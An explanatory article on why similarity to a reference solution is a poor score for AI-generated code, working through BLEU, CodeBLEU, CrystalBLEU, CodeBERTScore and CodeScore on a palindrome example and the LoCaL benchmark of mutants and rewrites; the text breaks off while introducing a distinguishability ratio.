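# Why similarity to a reference solution is a poor score for AI-generated code, and what better measures must capture

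## What does it mean to score generated code against a reference solution?

Code generation is the task of producing a program from a description in ordinary language. Large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text, now do this routinely, and anyone who builds or compares such models needs to know how good their programs are. There are usually too many programs to read. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, by drawing 200 programs for each of 164 problems, or 32,800 programs in all. Researchers therefore score programs automatically. One long-standing way is to measure how closely each program resembles a known good answer, called the reference solution.

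Evaluating generated code starts with a benchmark, which is a collection of programming tasks. Each task has a description, often with some surrounding code, such as the name and arguments of the function to write. Some tasks come with a reference solution, a program that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. Some come with tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. The program being evaluated is called the candidate. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) reviewed fourteen benchmarks and found that the choice of score depends on which of these parts a benchmark contains.

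A similarity metric compares the candidate with the reference solution without running either. Execution means running the candidate on the tests and checking the output. A model judge is a language model that reads the candidate, usually along with the task description, and grades it.

### A palindrome checker and two candidates

A small example adapted from *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) shows how much these approaches can differ. The task is to write a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards.

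```python
# Reference solution
def is_palindrome(text):
    for i in range(len(text)):
        if text[i] != text[len(text) - 1 - i]:
            return False
    return True

# Candidate A
def is_palindrome(text):
    for i in range(len(text)):
        if text[i] == text[len(text) - 1 - i]:
            return False
    return True

# Candidate B
def is_palindrome(text):
    return text == text[::-1]
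```

The reference solution loops through the string, compares each character with the one in the mirrored position, and returns False at the first mismatch (`!=` means "is not equal to"). Candidate A differs from it by one character, with `==` ("is equal to") in place of `!=`, so it returns False at the first match instead. Candidate B has no loop and checks whether the string is the same as its reversal, which is written `text[::-1]` in Python.

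There are twelve strings of length two and three over the letters a and b, few enough to run by hand:

| Input | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa, bb | True | False | True |
| ab, ba | False | True | False |
| aaa, aba, bab, bbb | True | False | True |
| aab, abb, baa, bba | False | False | False |

B agrees with the reference on all 12 strings. A agrees on 4, and only by accident. The middle character of an odd-length string is its own mirror image, so A always finds a match there and returns False. That is the right answer for the four strings in the last row.

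### Correct, equivalent, similar

A program is functionally correct if it does what the task asks. What the task asks can be unclear, because it is described in prose. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, calls natural language an ambiguous and incomplete specification, for which tests or a reference program have to stand in. For example, the reference solution for a palindrome checker returns False for "Level" because "L" and "l" are different characters, but the user might have wanted a program that ignores case.

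Functional equivalence is a relation between two programs, regardless of the task. They are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. Dristi and Dwyer mention a function whose arguments are a sorted list and the length of that list. Two solutions can be equivalent even if they behave differently when given an unsorted list or a false length. Equivalent programs can also reach their outputs in different ways. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) compares a loop that computes one row of a fractal image with an optimized version of the same loop. The two are equivalent, even though partway through one run a pair of variables holds (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimized version.

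A short argument, unlike the twelve matching outputs, proves that B is equivalent to the reference. The reference returns True exactly when every character matches the one in the mirrored position, which is what it means for a string to equal its own reversal. Equivalence is harder to prove for most pairs of programs. As *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes, it is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every pair.

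Functional similarity is the share of tested inputs on which two programs behave alike. It is 12 out of 12 for B and 4 out of 12, or a third, for A. Dristi and Dwyer print 0.00 for the broken version in their figure. That is correct for the four strings of length two but not in general, because the broken version matches the reference on "aab".

Functional similarity depends on the inputs as well as the two programs being compared. A agrees with the reference on 24 of the 32 strings of length five over a and b. Over the whole lowercase alphabet, it agrees on 675 of every 676 strings of that length, because A wrongly returns False for palindromes and hardly any of these strings are palindromes. The bug is the same in both cases, so a figure for functional similarity means little until one knows where the inputs came from.

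Surface similarity is how alike two programs look, in their text or in their syntactic structure. Dristi and Dwyer measure it by averaging two numbers. The first is based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one program into the other. The second is based on comparing syntax trees, the nested structures that a parser builds from code. On their versions of the three programs (their B also renames the argument), A has a surface similarity of 0.99 to the reference and B has 0.48, although B behaves far more like the reference.

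### Pass@k

When tests exist, the usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. It allows for multiple samples because language models generate code with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce both working and broken programs. According to Paul and colleagues, the idea goes back to Kulal and others, who in 2019 asked a model for 100 programs per task and counted the task as solved if any of them passed.

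One could estimate pass@k by drawing k programs and looking for a success, but the result would jump around from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each task, then average over tasks. The denominator counts the ways to pick k programs out of n. The numerator counts the ways to pick k programs that all fail. Their ratio is the chance of picking nothing but failures, and one minus that is the chance of at least one success.

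Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the plain success rate. For k = 5 there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven failed programs and 252 ways to pick any five of the ten, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 from the success rate as 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, is biased. This estimate treats the five picks as if the same failed program could be picked twice.

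The same ten programs thus score 0.3 or 0.92 depending on k, so it is important to check k before comparing two published results. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues point out that the larger figure amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best sample, which a programmer without tests cannot do. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pass@1 as its main setting, on the grounds that developers tend to look at one solution. It also reports the average share of tests passed, which gives partial credit. If the twelve strings above were the tests, Candidate A would fail under pass@1 but score a third of a point under this measure.

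Here, "correct" means only that a program passed the tests it was run on. HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

### Reading a correlation

To check whether a similarity metric can stand in for tests, researchers usually report the correlation between its scores and the test results. A rank correlation, commonly Spearman's or Kendall's, measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed order. A point-biserial correlation applies when one quantity is a yes or no, such as whether a program passes all tests. It is high when passing programs tend to get clearly higher scores than failing ones. Naik's value of 0.16 for a metric based on embeddings (lists of numbers by which a neural network represents code) is weak, meaning that the scores of passing and failing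 programs largely overlap.

### Why researchers compare with a reference at all

Researchers who trained neural networks to write code borrowed similarity metrics from machine translation. BLEU (2002) rates a translation by the short runs of words it shares with reference translations. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) credits BLEU with speeding up the whole field of machine translation, since developers could now tune their systems against an automatic score. The same paper describes measuring this kind of overlap as the most popular way to evaluate generated code, and in 2021 Chen and colleagues found that most evaluations of code models still matched samples against a reference.

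Ren and colleagues argued that counting only exact copies of the reference is too strict because it underrates programs that express the same logic differently (Candidate B would score zero). They considered running the code impractical because the evaluator has to set up a separate environment for each programming language, with its own compilers and computing resources. They instead proposed CodeBLEU, which extends BLEU by also comparing syntax trees and how values pass from one variable to another.

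Their complaint about execution had some merit, and still does, because someone must write the tests and build an environment in which the code will run. Chen and colleagues also needed a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops an untrusted program from damaging the host machine or reaching the network. A similarity metric needs only a reference solution and takes a fraction of a second to compute.

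Similarity scoring also works on code that can't be run. *SciCodePile* (2026), a collection of scientific code, includes tasks where a model must restore 256 missing tokens (the word-like units a model splits text into) from the middle of a file. These fragments are scored with BLEU and CodeBLEU, while a separate group of tasks in the benchmark comes with tests and a sandbox.

Similarity scores are also attractive because they change gradually. Early in training, a model's pass rate may stay near zero for a long time, so its developers can't use it to tell whether the model is improving. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses CodeBLEU as a smooth signal of whether training is stable but never to choose between models, which seems sensible.

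Similarity metrics remain common. Dristi and Dwyer searched the literature from 2021 to 2025 for papers that used any of four such metrics in an evaluation, excluding papers that only mentioned one. CodeBLEU was the most common, with 93 papers, though the count does not show how many relied on it alone. Some papers report it alongside test results. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026), for example, calls CodeBLEU a "similarity metric" and reserves the term "correctness metrics" for the shares of programs that compile and that pass the tests.

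Two recent surveys give a different impression. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard for modern benchmarks, and *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in research on code generation. Both impressions are probably right, because similarity metrics are still used where tests are missing. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of software for embedded devices such as industrial controllers. Its 610 translation tasks, which move a function from one operating system to another, are scored by pass@1 using tests made for the benchmark, on the grounds that the quality of a translation depends on "semantic equivalence rather than syntactic similarity". Its 1,426 code generation tasks are scored with CodeBLEU. The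 same reasoning applies just as well to code generation, but a function that depends on the rest of an embedded project is much harder to run on its own.

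## How do similarity metrics turn two programs into a number?

Most similarity metrics for code, including CodeBLEU, are either variants of BLEU or attempts to replace it. BLEU contains nothing specific to code.

### BLEU

*BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. To measure closeness, the metric first splits both texts into tokens, which in source code are names, keywords, numbers, operators and punctuation marks. An n-gram is a run of n tokens in a row, and n-gram precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur anywhere in the reference.

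Plain precision can give a bad translation a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate translation that consists of the word "the" seven times. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the number of times the word occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the precision falls to 2/7.

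Matching single tokens ignores their order, so BLEU computes the clipped precision four times, for runs of one, two, three and four tokens. It then takes the geometric mean of the four values, which is the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues chose this over an ordinary average because precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer.

Precision alone also rewards very short candidates. The two-word candidate "of the" has perfect precision against a reference that contains that phrase. BLEU deals with this by multiplying the result by a brevity penalty, which is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and shrinks quickly below that. For "of the" against a sixteen-word reference, the penalty is e⁻⁷, less than a thousandth. With r for the length of the reference, c for the length of the candidate and p₁ to p₄ for the four precisions, the whole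 formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. Papineni and colleagues left recall out of BLEU because they had several reference translations per sentence, each worded differently. Recall over all of them would be higher for "I always invariably perpetually do" than for "I always do".

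The palindrome programs from the previous section are short enough to score by hand. Not counting indentation and line breaks, the reference solution and Candidate A (the one with the wrong operator) each have 39 tokens, and Candidate B (the correct one-liner) has 16.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens matched | 38/39 | 15/16 |
| Runs of two | 36/38 | 8/15 |
| Runs of three | 34/37 | 4/14 |
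| Runs of four | 32/36 | 3/13 |
| Geometric mean | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.93 | 0.10 |

A's wrong operator causes mismatches in one token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, and everything else matches. B scores almost as well as A on single tokens, since `==` is the only one of its sixteen that the reference lacks. It loses most of its score on the longer runs, and the brevity penalty then cuts the remainder by three quarters. In translation, a text less than half as long as the reference has almost certainly left something out, but B is short because Python has a compact way to reverse a string.

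B's remaining 0.10 is also slightly inflated, because all three of its matching runs of four come from the line `def is_palindrome(text):`, which the task prescribes. Scoring only the function bodies lowers B's BLEU to zero, since B then shares no run of four with the reference and p₄ is zero, while A still gets 0.92.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) point out in *Out of the BLEU* that a candidate can get six of seven tokens right and still score zero if the fourth is wrong, because every run of four tokens then includes the error. Researchers have proposed several smoothing methods that replace the zero with a small number, but the score then depends on the method.

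Papineni and colleagues expected zeros to be extremely rare because they designed BLEU for whole test sets. It adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing, so one sentence without a match has little effect on the score. They also warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgment. For example, if all the references happen to say "economy of East Asia", BLEU penalizes the fluent translation "East Asian economy". They argued that such accidents cancel out when the test set has many sentences and the references come from several translators with different styles. A code benchmark usually supplies one reference solution per task, and people often want a score for one function, in which case neither condition holds.

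### Edit similarity, chrF and ROUGE-L

Edit similarity skips the tokens and compares characters. It is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer program:

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\max(\text{length of candidate},\ \text{length of reference})}$$

The palindrome reference has 143 characters, counting spaces and line breaks. A is one substitution away from it, so its edit similarity is 1 − 1/143, or 0.99. Turning the reference into B takes 89 deletions and 6 substitutions, so B's similarity is 1 − 95/143, or 0.34. Naik treats this number as a proxy for the effort of editing a candidate into the reference. That makes sense for A if the programmer knows where the bug is, but B doesn't need any of the 95 edits.

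The metric chrF, also from machine translation, lies between BLEU and edit similarity. It removes the spaces and compares runs of one to six characters. Averaging the precision over the six lengths gives P, averaging the recall gives R, and chrF combines the two:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The standard setting is β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Because it works on characters, chrF needs no rules for splitting text into tokens, and it gives partial credit for near misses. A candidate that writes `max_val` where the reference has `max_value` loses the whole token under BLEU but only a few character runs under chrF. (Naik prints a different formula under the same name, which counts errors and compares lengths, so the chrF figures in that paper call for some caution.)

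ROUGE-L and METEOR, two more metrics from language research, often appear in comparisons. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Evtikhiev and Sokolov illustrate it with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman killed police" shares only two and scores 0.5. Of the palindrome programs, A shares 38 tokens in order with the reference and scores 0.97, while B shares 12 and scores 0.44. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with the same stem, and lowers the score when the matched words are scattered.

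### CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues objected that BLEU ignores what makes code different from prose. A programming language has a small set of keywords, which they considered more important than other tokens. Code has a tree structure, and its instructions have one fixed meaning. CodeBLEU keeps BLEU as one of four parts and adds a part for each of these differences:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1 N + w_2 K + w_3 T + w_4 D$$

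N is the ordinary BLEU score, K is a version of BLEU that counts keywords more heavily, T is the match between the two programs' syntax trees, and D is the match between their data flows. The weights on the four terms add up to one.

The keyword part uses only single tokens and counts each keyword five times as heavily as any other token. The brevity penalty applies here too.

The third part compares syntax trees, in which, for example, a loop is a node and the statements inside it are its branches. CodeBLEU removes the leaves, which hold the names of variables and functions, so that naming does not affect the comparison. It then lists every subtree of the reference and computes the share that also occurs in the candidate.

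The last part of CodeBLEU compares data flow. For each use of a variable, it records a link to the variable the value came from. It renames the variables in order of appearance (var_0, var_1 and so on) so that their original names don't affect the comparison, then computes the share of the reference's links that the candidate reproduces. Ren and colleagues motivate this part with a function that computes a mean and should end in `return y`. A candidate ending in `return x` returns the wrong value but has a BLEU score of 95.47 out of 100 and a perfect tree match. Its links differ from the reference's because the returned value comes from a different variable.

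In one of two further examples from the CodeBLEU paper, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. Its BLEU score is 75.71, and the keyword-weighted version is 76.46. The tree and data-flow scores are both 100, so CodeBLEU, which here weights all four parts equally, is 88.04. This is better than BLEU, but a harmless renaming still lowers the score by about twelve points because token matching makes up half the weight.

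The other candidate converts the result to the wrong type, uses a variable it never declares and lacks a closing brace. It scores 75.43 on BLEU and 69.73 on CodeBLEU. Ren and colleagues present the lower CodeBLEU score as a penalty for the errors, but the penalty is less than six points for a program that will not compile.

These examples give each of the four parts a weight of 0.25. Ren and colleagues tried seven combinations and recommend 0.1 for each of the two token parts and 0.4 for each of the other two, because this agreed best with human ratings. It improved the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.005 over equal weights, with three or four systems compared per task, which is weak evidence for preferring either set. Both sets are in use, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov, for instance, define CodeBLEU with the 0.1 and 0.4 weights.

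On Candidate A, the new parts make matters worse. The operators `==` and `!=` are leaves in the kind of tree CodeBLEU uses, so removing the leaves makes A's tree identical to the reference's. The data-flow part is no help either. It records where values come from and ignores what the program does with them, so swapping one comparison for another changes no link. Both parts equal 1. The keyword-weighted part is 70/71, since eight of the 39 tokens are keywords worth five each and the wrong operator is worth only one. With equal weights, CodeBLEU for A is

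$$\frac{0.93 + 0.99 + 1 + 1}{4} \approx 0.98$$

The score rises to 0.99 with the recommended weights. Ren and colleagues describe the data-flow part as a measure of "logic correctness", but giving it more weight raises the score of a program whose logic is inverted.

B scores poorly on the same parts. Its tree has no loop, if-statement or nested calls, so it can match only small pieces of the reference's tree, such as the argument list. Its data flow can match some links from the argument `text` to its later uses, but none of the links through the loop variable `i`.

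Other metrics rely more heavily on structure. RUBY compares program dependency graphs, which show how the statements of a program depend on one another. If it cannot build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that also fails, it compares token sequences by edit distance. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes TSED, which computes the edit distance between the two programs' syntax trees.

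Published definitions of the same metric sometimes differ. Evtikhiev and Sokolov illustrate the keyword-weighted part with the reference `for x in lst` and the candidate `for x of`. The matching tokens are `for`, with a weight of 5, and `x`, with a weight of 1. Evtikhiev and Sokolov divide the sum, 6, by the reference's total weight of 12, while Ren and colleagues' formula divides it by the candidate's total weight of 7. After the brevity penalty, the scores are 0.36 and 0.61, respectively.

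### CrystalBLEU

*CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) addresses a different defect in BLEU. Unrelated programs in the same language share many token sequences because the syntax requires them, whereas unrelated English sentences share few phrases. In Python, almost every function contains `) :`, and a large share of loops begin with `for i in range (`. BLEU counts these matches, so part of its score shows only that both programs are written in Python.

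CrystalBLEU ignores the most common token sequences but is otherwise the same as BLEU. Its code collects all runs of one to four tokens from a large body of programs and finds the k most frequent. When it scores a candidate, it leaves these out of both the matches and the totals.

CrystalBLEU and CodeBLEU both attempt to improve BLEU, but they treat common keywords in opposite ways. CodeBLEU multiplies the weight of keywords such as `return` and `if` by five. CrystalBLEU is likely to discard them because they are among the most frequent tokens in any large collection of code. CrystalBLEU's approach seems better justified, since sharing a token that occurs in nearly every function is weak evidence that two programs are similar.

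CrystalBLEU's score depends heavily on k, the number of most common n-grams it ignores. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write driving scenarios, uses k = 500 on Eghbali and Pradel's recommendation and gives 100 to 1,000 as the workable range for Java and C++. Naik uses 50 for Python, as do Dristi and Dwyer, who say the right cut-off for Python needs further study. Even at 50, they found that CrystalBLEU often returns zero because the filter removes nearly everything some pairs have in common.

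For the palindrome programs, a typical list would contain the brackets, the colon and `return`. A would keep a high score because most of its rarer sequences also match the reference. The remaining overlap between B and the reference would be mostly the function's name and its argument.

### BERTScore and CodeBERTScore

All the metrics so far require exact matches of some kind, whether of tokens, characters or subtrees. Zhang and colleagues' *BERTScore* (2019) relaxed this for translations by comparing embeddings. Each token's embedding depends on its surroundings as well as on the token itself, so `text` gets a different list of numbers in `len(text)` than in `text[i]`. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as arrows in space:

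$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to code. It uses separate networks for Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript, each made by further training CodeBERT, a model of programming languages, to fill in hidden tokens in code from GitHub. To score a candidate, it puts the task description before the reference solution and before the candidate, and runs each combination through the network, so that the description influences the embeddings of the code. It then discards the embeddings of the description and of brackets, commas and other punctuation, but keeps those of arithmetic operators.

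For the tokens that remain, CodeBERTScore computes the cosine similarity of every candidate token with every reference token. Each token is then paired with its best match on the other side. Suppose a candidate has two tokens, the reference has three, and the similarities are as follows:

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate token 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
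| Candidate token 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Precision is the average of the best value in each row, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Recall is the average of the best value in each column, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.77. Unlike BLEU, which clips repeated matches, this method lets two tokens share the same best match, as reference tokens 2 and 3 do here. Both averages can optionally give rare tokens more weight, which reduces the influence of common tokens less drastically than CrystalBLEU, which ignores the common n-grams on its list.

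The last step combines precision P and recall R into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\qquad\qquad F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F3 weights recall much more heavily. In the small example, F1 is 0.81 and F3 is 0.77. Zhou and colleagues use F1 when they compare the metric with human preferences and F3 when they compare it with test results. They also take the embeddings from a different layer of the network for each programming language. CodeBERTScore results in two papers may therefore come from different calculations.

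A metric can compare one embedding per program instead of comparing tokens one by one. A network compresses each program into a single list of numbers, for instance by averaging its tokens' lists, and the score is the cosine between the two programs' lists. This is convenient for searching a large collection, since each program needs only one stored list. But the score can't be traced to particular tokens, and changing one token in a long program moves the average very little. CodeBERTScore compares individual tokens and keeps a full table of pairs, so one can look up which token matched which.

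Zhou and colleagues print some of these tables. In one, the network pairs the pieces of `math.sqrt(x)` with those of `x ** 0.5`, which have only the `x` in common. In another, it aligns `os.rmdir(folder)` with `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, and they comment that both delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` works only on an empty folder, while `shutil.rmtree` also deletes everything inside, so a programmer who received the second in place of the first could lose a lot of files. The example is meant to show that the metric captures meaning. It shows that the embeddings bring together code with a similar purpose, but such code need not be functionally equivalent.

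For Candidate A, nearly every token has an identical partner in nearly identical surroundings, so the score should be close to 1. The one token that differs, `!=`, may be excluded from the matching, because Zhou and colleagues say that they drop all non-alphanumeric tokens except arithmetic operators, and `!=` is a comparison operator. If so, the bug can affect the score only through small shifts in the embeddings of neighboring tokens. For B, precision should be fairly high, because `return`, `text` and the function's name all have obvious partners. Recall should be lower, because `for`, `range`, `len` and `False` have none. But each of these tokens still receives the value of its best match, and with embeddings of this kind even a poor match has a high cosine.

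### CodeScore

CodeBERT was trained to fill in missing tokens, which gave it no information about what happens when a program runs. CodeScore (2023) was designed to add that information. Its developers ran candidates on tests, recorded the share of tests each one passed, and trained a language model to predict from the text alone both that share and whether the code runs at all. The model takes the candidate together with the reference solution, the task description or both, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Only the training data requires running code, so CodeScore grades a new candidate without executing it.

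This gives the number an intended meaning that CodeBLEU and the other scores lack. A CodeScore of 0.4 is a prediction that the candidate would pass 40% of the tests. If the twelve short strings from the previous section were the tests, the correct scores would be 0.33 for A and 1 for B. The model's actual output can't be calculated by hand because there is no formula to follow.

CodeScore's prediction depends on the tests behind its training data. Dristi and Dwyer report just over 100 tests per pair of programs in the data published with CodeScore, and note that nobody checked whether the inputs respected the dependencies between a function's arguments. As Candidate A showed, the share of inputs that a broken program gets right varies greatly with the choice of inputs. A model trained on such shares reflects the habits of whoever wrote the tests. CodeScore also works only on Python, while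 BLEU and CrystalBLEU work on any language that can be split into tokens.

### What counts as a high score

Nearly all these metrics produce numbers between 0 and 1 in practice, so it is natural to compare them. The first three columns of numbers below come from Naik, who computed most of the metrics for the output of ten language models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The last two come from Dristi and Dwyer, who scored pairs of equivalent Python programs that solve the same problem, and unrelated pairs that solve different problems.

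| Metric | Median (Naik) | Mean (Naik) | Standard deviation (Naik) | Unrelated pairs (Dristi and Dwyer) | Equivalent pairs (Dristi and Dwyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0.009 | 0.093 | – | – |
| CrystalBLEU | 0 | 0.037 | 0.117 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| BLEU | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.212 | – | – |
| CodeBLEU | 0.186 | 0.215 | 0.177 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| chrF | 0.323 | 0.350 | 0.205 | – | – |
| CodeBERTScore (F1 for Naik) | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.131 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
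| BERTScore | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.118 | – | – |
| CodeScore | – | – | – | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The same programs average 0.175 under BLEU and 0.876 under BERTScore. Naik concludes that the embedding metrics score models too high and the others score them too low. A simpler explanation may be that the metrics give unrelated programs different scores to begin with. CodeBERTScore gives two unrelated programs 0.71, so its average of 0.792 is less than a third of the way from unrelated to identical. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from papers that used different programs.

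Zhou and colleagues know about the high floor and offer a correction, which they take over from *BERTScore*. They measure the average score b of randomly paired, unrelated programs, which is 0.78 for Java and 0.76 for C++, and rescale:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

For Java, rescaling turns a raw CodeBERTScore of 0.89 into 0.5. This makes the scores easier to read without changing how candidates rank. However, a CodeBERTScore of 0.5 could then be either a fairly good rescaled score or a raw score far below what two unrelated programs would get.

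A metric whose scores fall in a narrow range can hide large differences between models. In Naik's data, GPT-4 solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems and CodeLLaMA-13B solved 1.8%. GPT-4's BLEU score was about ten times as high (0.325 compared with 0.032), but its BERTScore was only slightly higher (0.914 compared with 0.835). More than half of CrystalBLEU's scores are at or near zero, so it often cannot distinguish between two candidates.

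CodeScore's column is the oddest. Equivalent programs pass the same tests, so CodeScore should predict 1 for them, but its predictions averaged 0.59. Its predictions for programs that solve different problems should be near 0, but they averaged 0.45.

A score of 0.8 would be about three standard deviations above Naik's mean for BLEU, almost exactly average for CodeBERTScore and below average for BERTScore. Even scores from the same metric can't be compared across tasks. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the best system for generating code from descriptions scored 30.96 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, and human judges rated its output 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The weakest system for fixing bugs scored 80.81 but was rated 1.4. A buggy function and its corrected version are mostly the same text, so a system can get a high score even if it leaves the bug in place.

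## Why can wrong code outscore correct code?

A task specifies what a program must do and leaves almost everything else open. A correct program stays correct if you rename a variable, swap two independent lines or add a line that has no effect, and a completely different approach can also solve the task. Every task therefore has infinitely many correct solutions, and most of them look little like the reference solution. At the same time, changing a single token of the reference can change what it does. Because a similarity metric gives its highest scores to the programs closest to the reference, a copy with a one-token bug scores higher than almost any correct solution written independently.

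### How averaging hides a bug

Most similarity metrics average over tokens or short runs of tokens. CodeBERTScore's precision, for example, is the average of the best matches for the candidate's tokens. Suppose a candidate has 50 tokens. One is wrong, and its best match in the reference has a similarity of 0.8, while the other 49 match perfectly. Precision is then

$$\frac{49\times 1 + 0.8}{50} = 0.996$$

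so the bug costs 0.004. More generally, if k of n tokens differ and each has a best match of s, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{k\,(1-s)}{n}$$

The loss depends on how many tokens changed, how poorly the new ones match and how long the program is. It does not depend on what the change does to the output. (In a real network the embeddings of neighboring tokens also shift a little, which makes the loss somewhat larger.)

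This puts harmless changes at a disadvantage because they often affect more tokens than bugs do. If the candidate renames a variable that occurs six times in the same 50 tokens, and each occurrence has a best match of 0.95, the score drops by 6 × 0.05/50 = 0.006, which is more than it dropped for the bug. The gap is much wider under BLEU. One wrong token in the middle of a 50-token program breaks four of the 47 four-token runs and lowers the score to 0.95. Six renamed tokens, if far enough apart, break 24 of these runs and lower the score to 0.67.

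A bug also lowers the score less in a longer program. In a program of 500 tokens, the same wrong token lowers CodeBERTScore's precision by 0.0004, though the program is just as broken.

Giving important tokens more weight would help only if we knew which ones were important. In a loop that finds the largest number in a list, the line `if x > best: best = x` works equally well with `>=`. In a function that should accept only numbers above 8, the same substitution is a bug, because the function would then accept 8. To distinguish these cases, a metric would have to analyze what each program does.

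### No score can be right about every pair

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Given any program P, we can write a function f that runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise, and a function g that always returns 0. Both functions finish on every input n, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

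A similarity metric with a cutoff, such as one that calls two programs equivalent if they score above 0.9, also gives an answer for every pair. Any such metric must therefore be wrong about some pairs, whatever the cutoff.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the pairs in the proof are artificial and it doesn't establish how common the errors are. Tests can't determine equivalence for every pair either, but a single test on the string "aa" is enough to reject Candidate A, the palindrome checker with the wrong operator. Similarity metrics fail on easy cases like this one, and experiments are needed to measure how badly.

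### Broken copies and correct rewrites

Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie") out of 3,117 pairs of Python programs, most of which either look alike but behave differently or look different but behave the same. They started with reference solutions from four existing benchmarks. For 2,652 of the pairs, a tool called MutPy made a mutant, a copy with a small deliberate change such as a deleted operator or a loop that never runs. The other 465 pairs match a program with a faster version, either written by GPT-4 or taken from PIE, a benchmark of slow and fast programs. To label each pair, they ran both programs on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and recorded how often the outputs matched, a method called differential fuzzing.

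On average, the mutants have a surface similarity of 0.92 to the original but match its output on only 9% of inputs. Almost any test would therefore catch most of these bugs. The faster versions have a surface similarity of 0.64 but match its output on 98.5% of inputs.

Dristi and Dwyer scored 1,000 pairs of programs from PIE, each made up of a slow program and a fast one that do the same thing. A metric of functional similarity should give every pair the same score. Instead the scores rose and fell with surface similarity, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. CodeBLEU's correlation is high partly because both it and the measure of surface similarity compare syntax trees. CodeBERTScore doesn't compare trees, so its correlation is stronger evidence that a metric can follow surface similarity rather than behavior.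 CodeScore's low correlation is only weak evidence in its favor, because Dristi and Dwyer found that its scores for unfamiliar programs also vary widely for reasons they could not identify.

The next experiment uses a measure called distinguishability, which Eghbali and Pradel introduced along with CrystalBLEU. It is a ratio:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score of equivalent pairs}}{\text{average score of non-equivalent pairs}}$$

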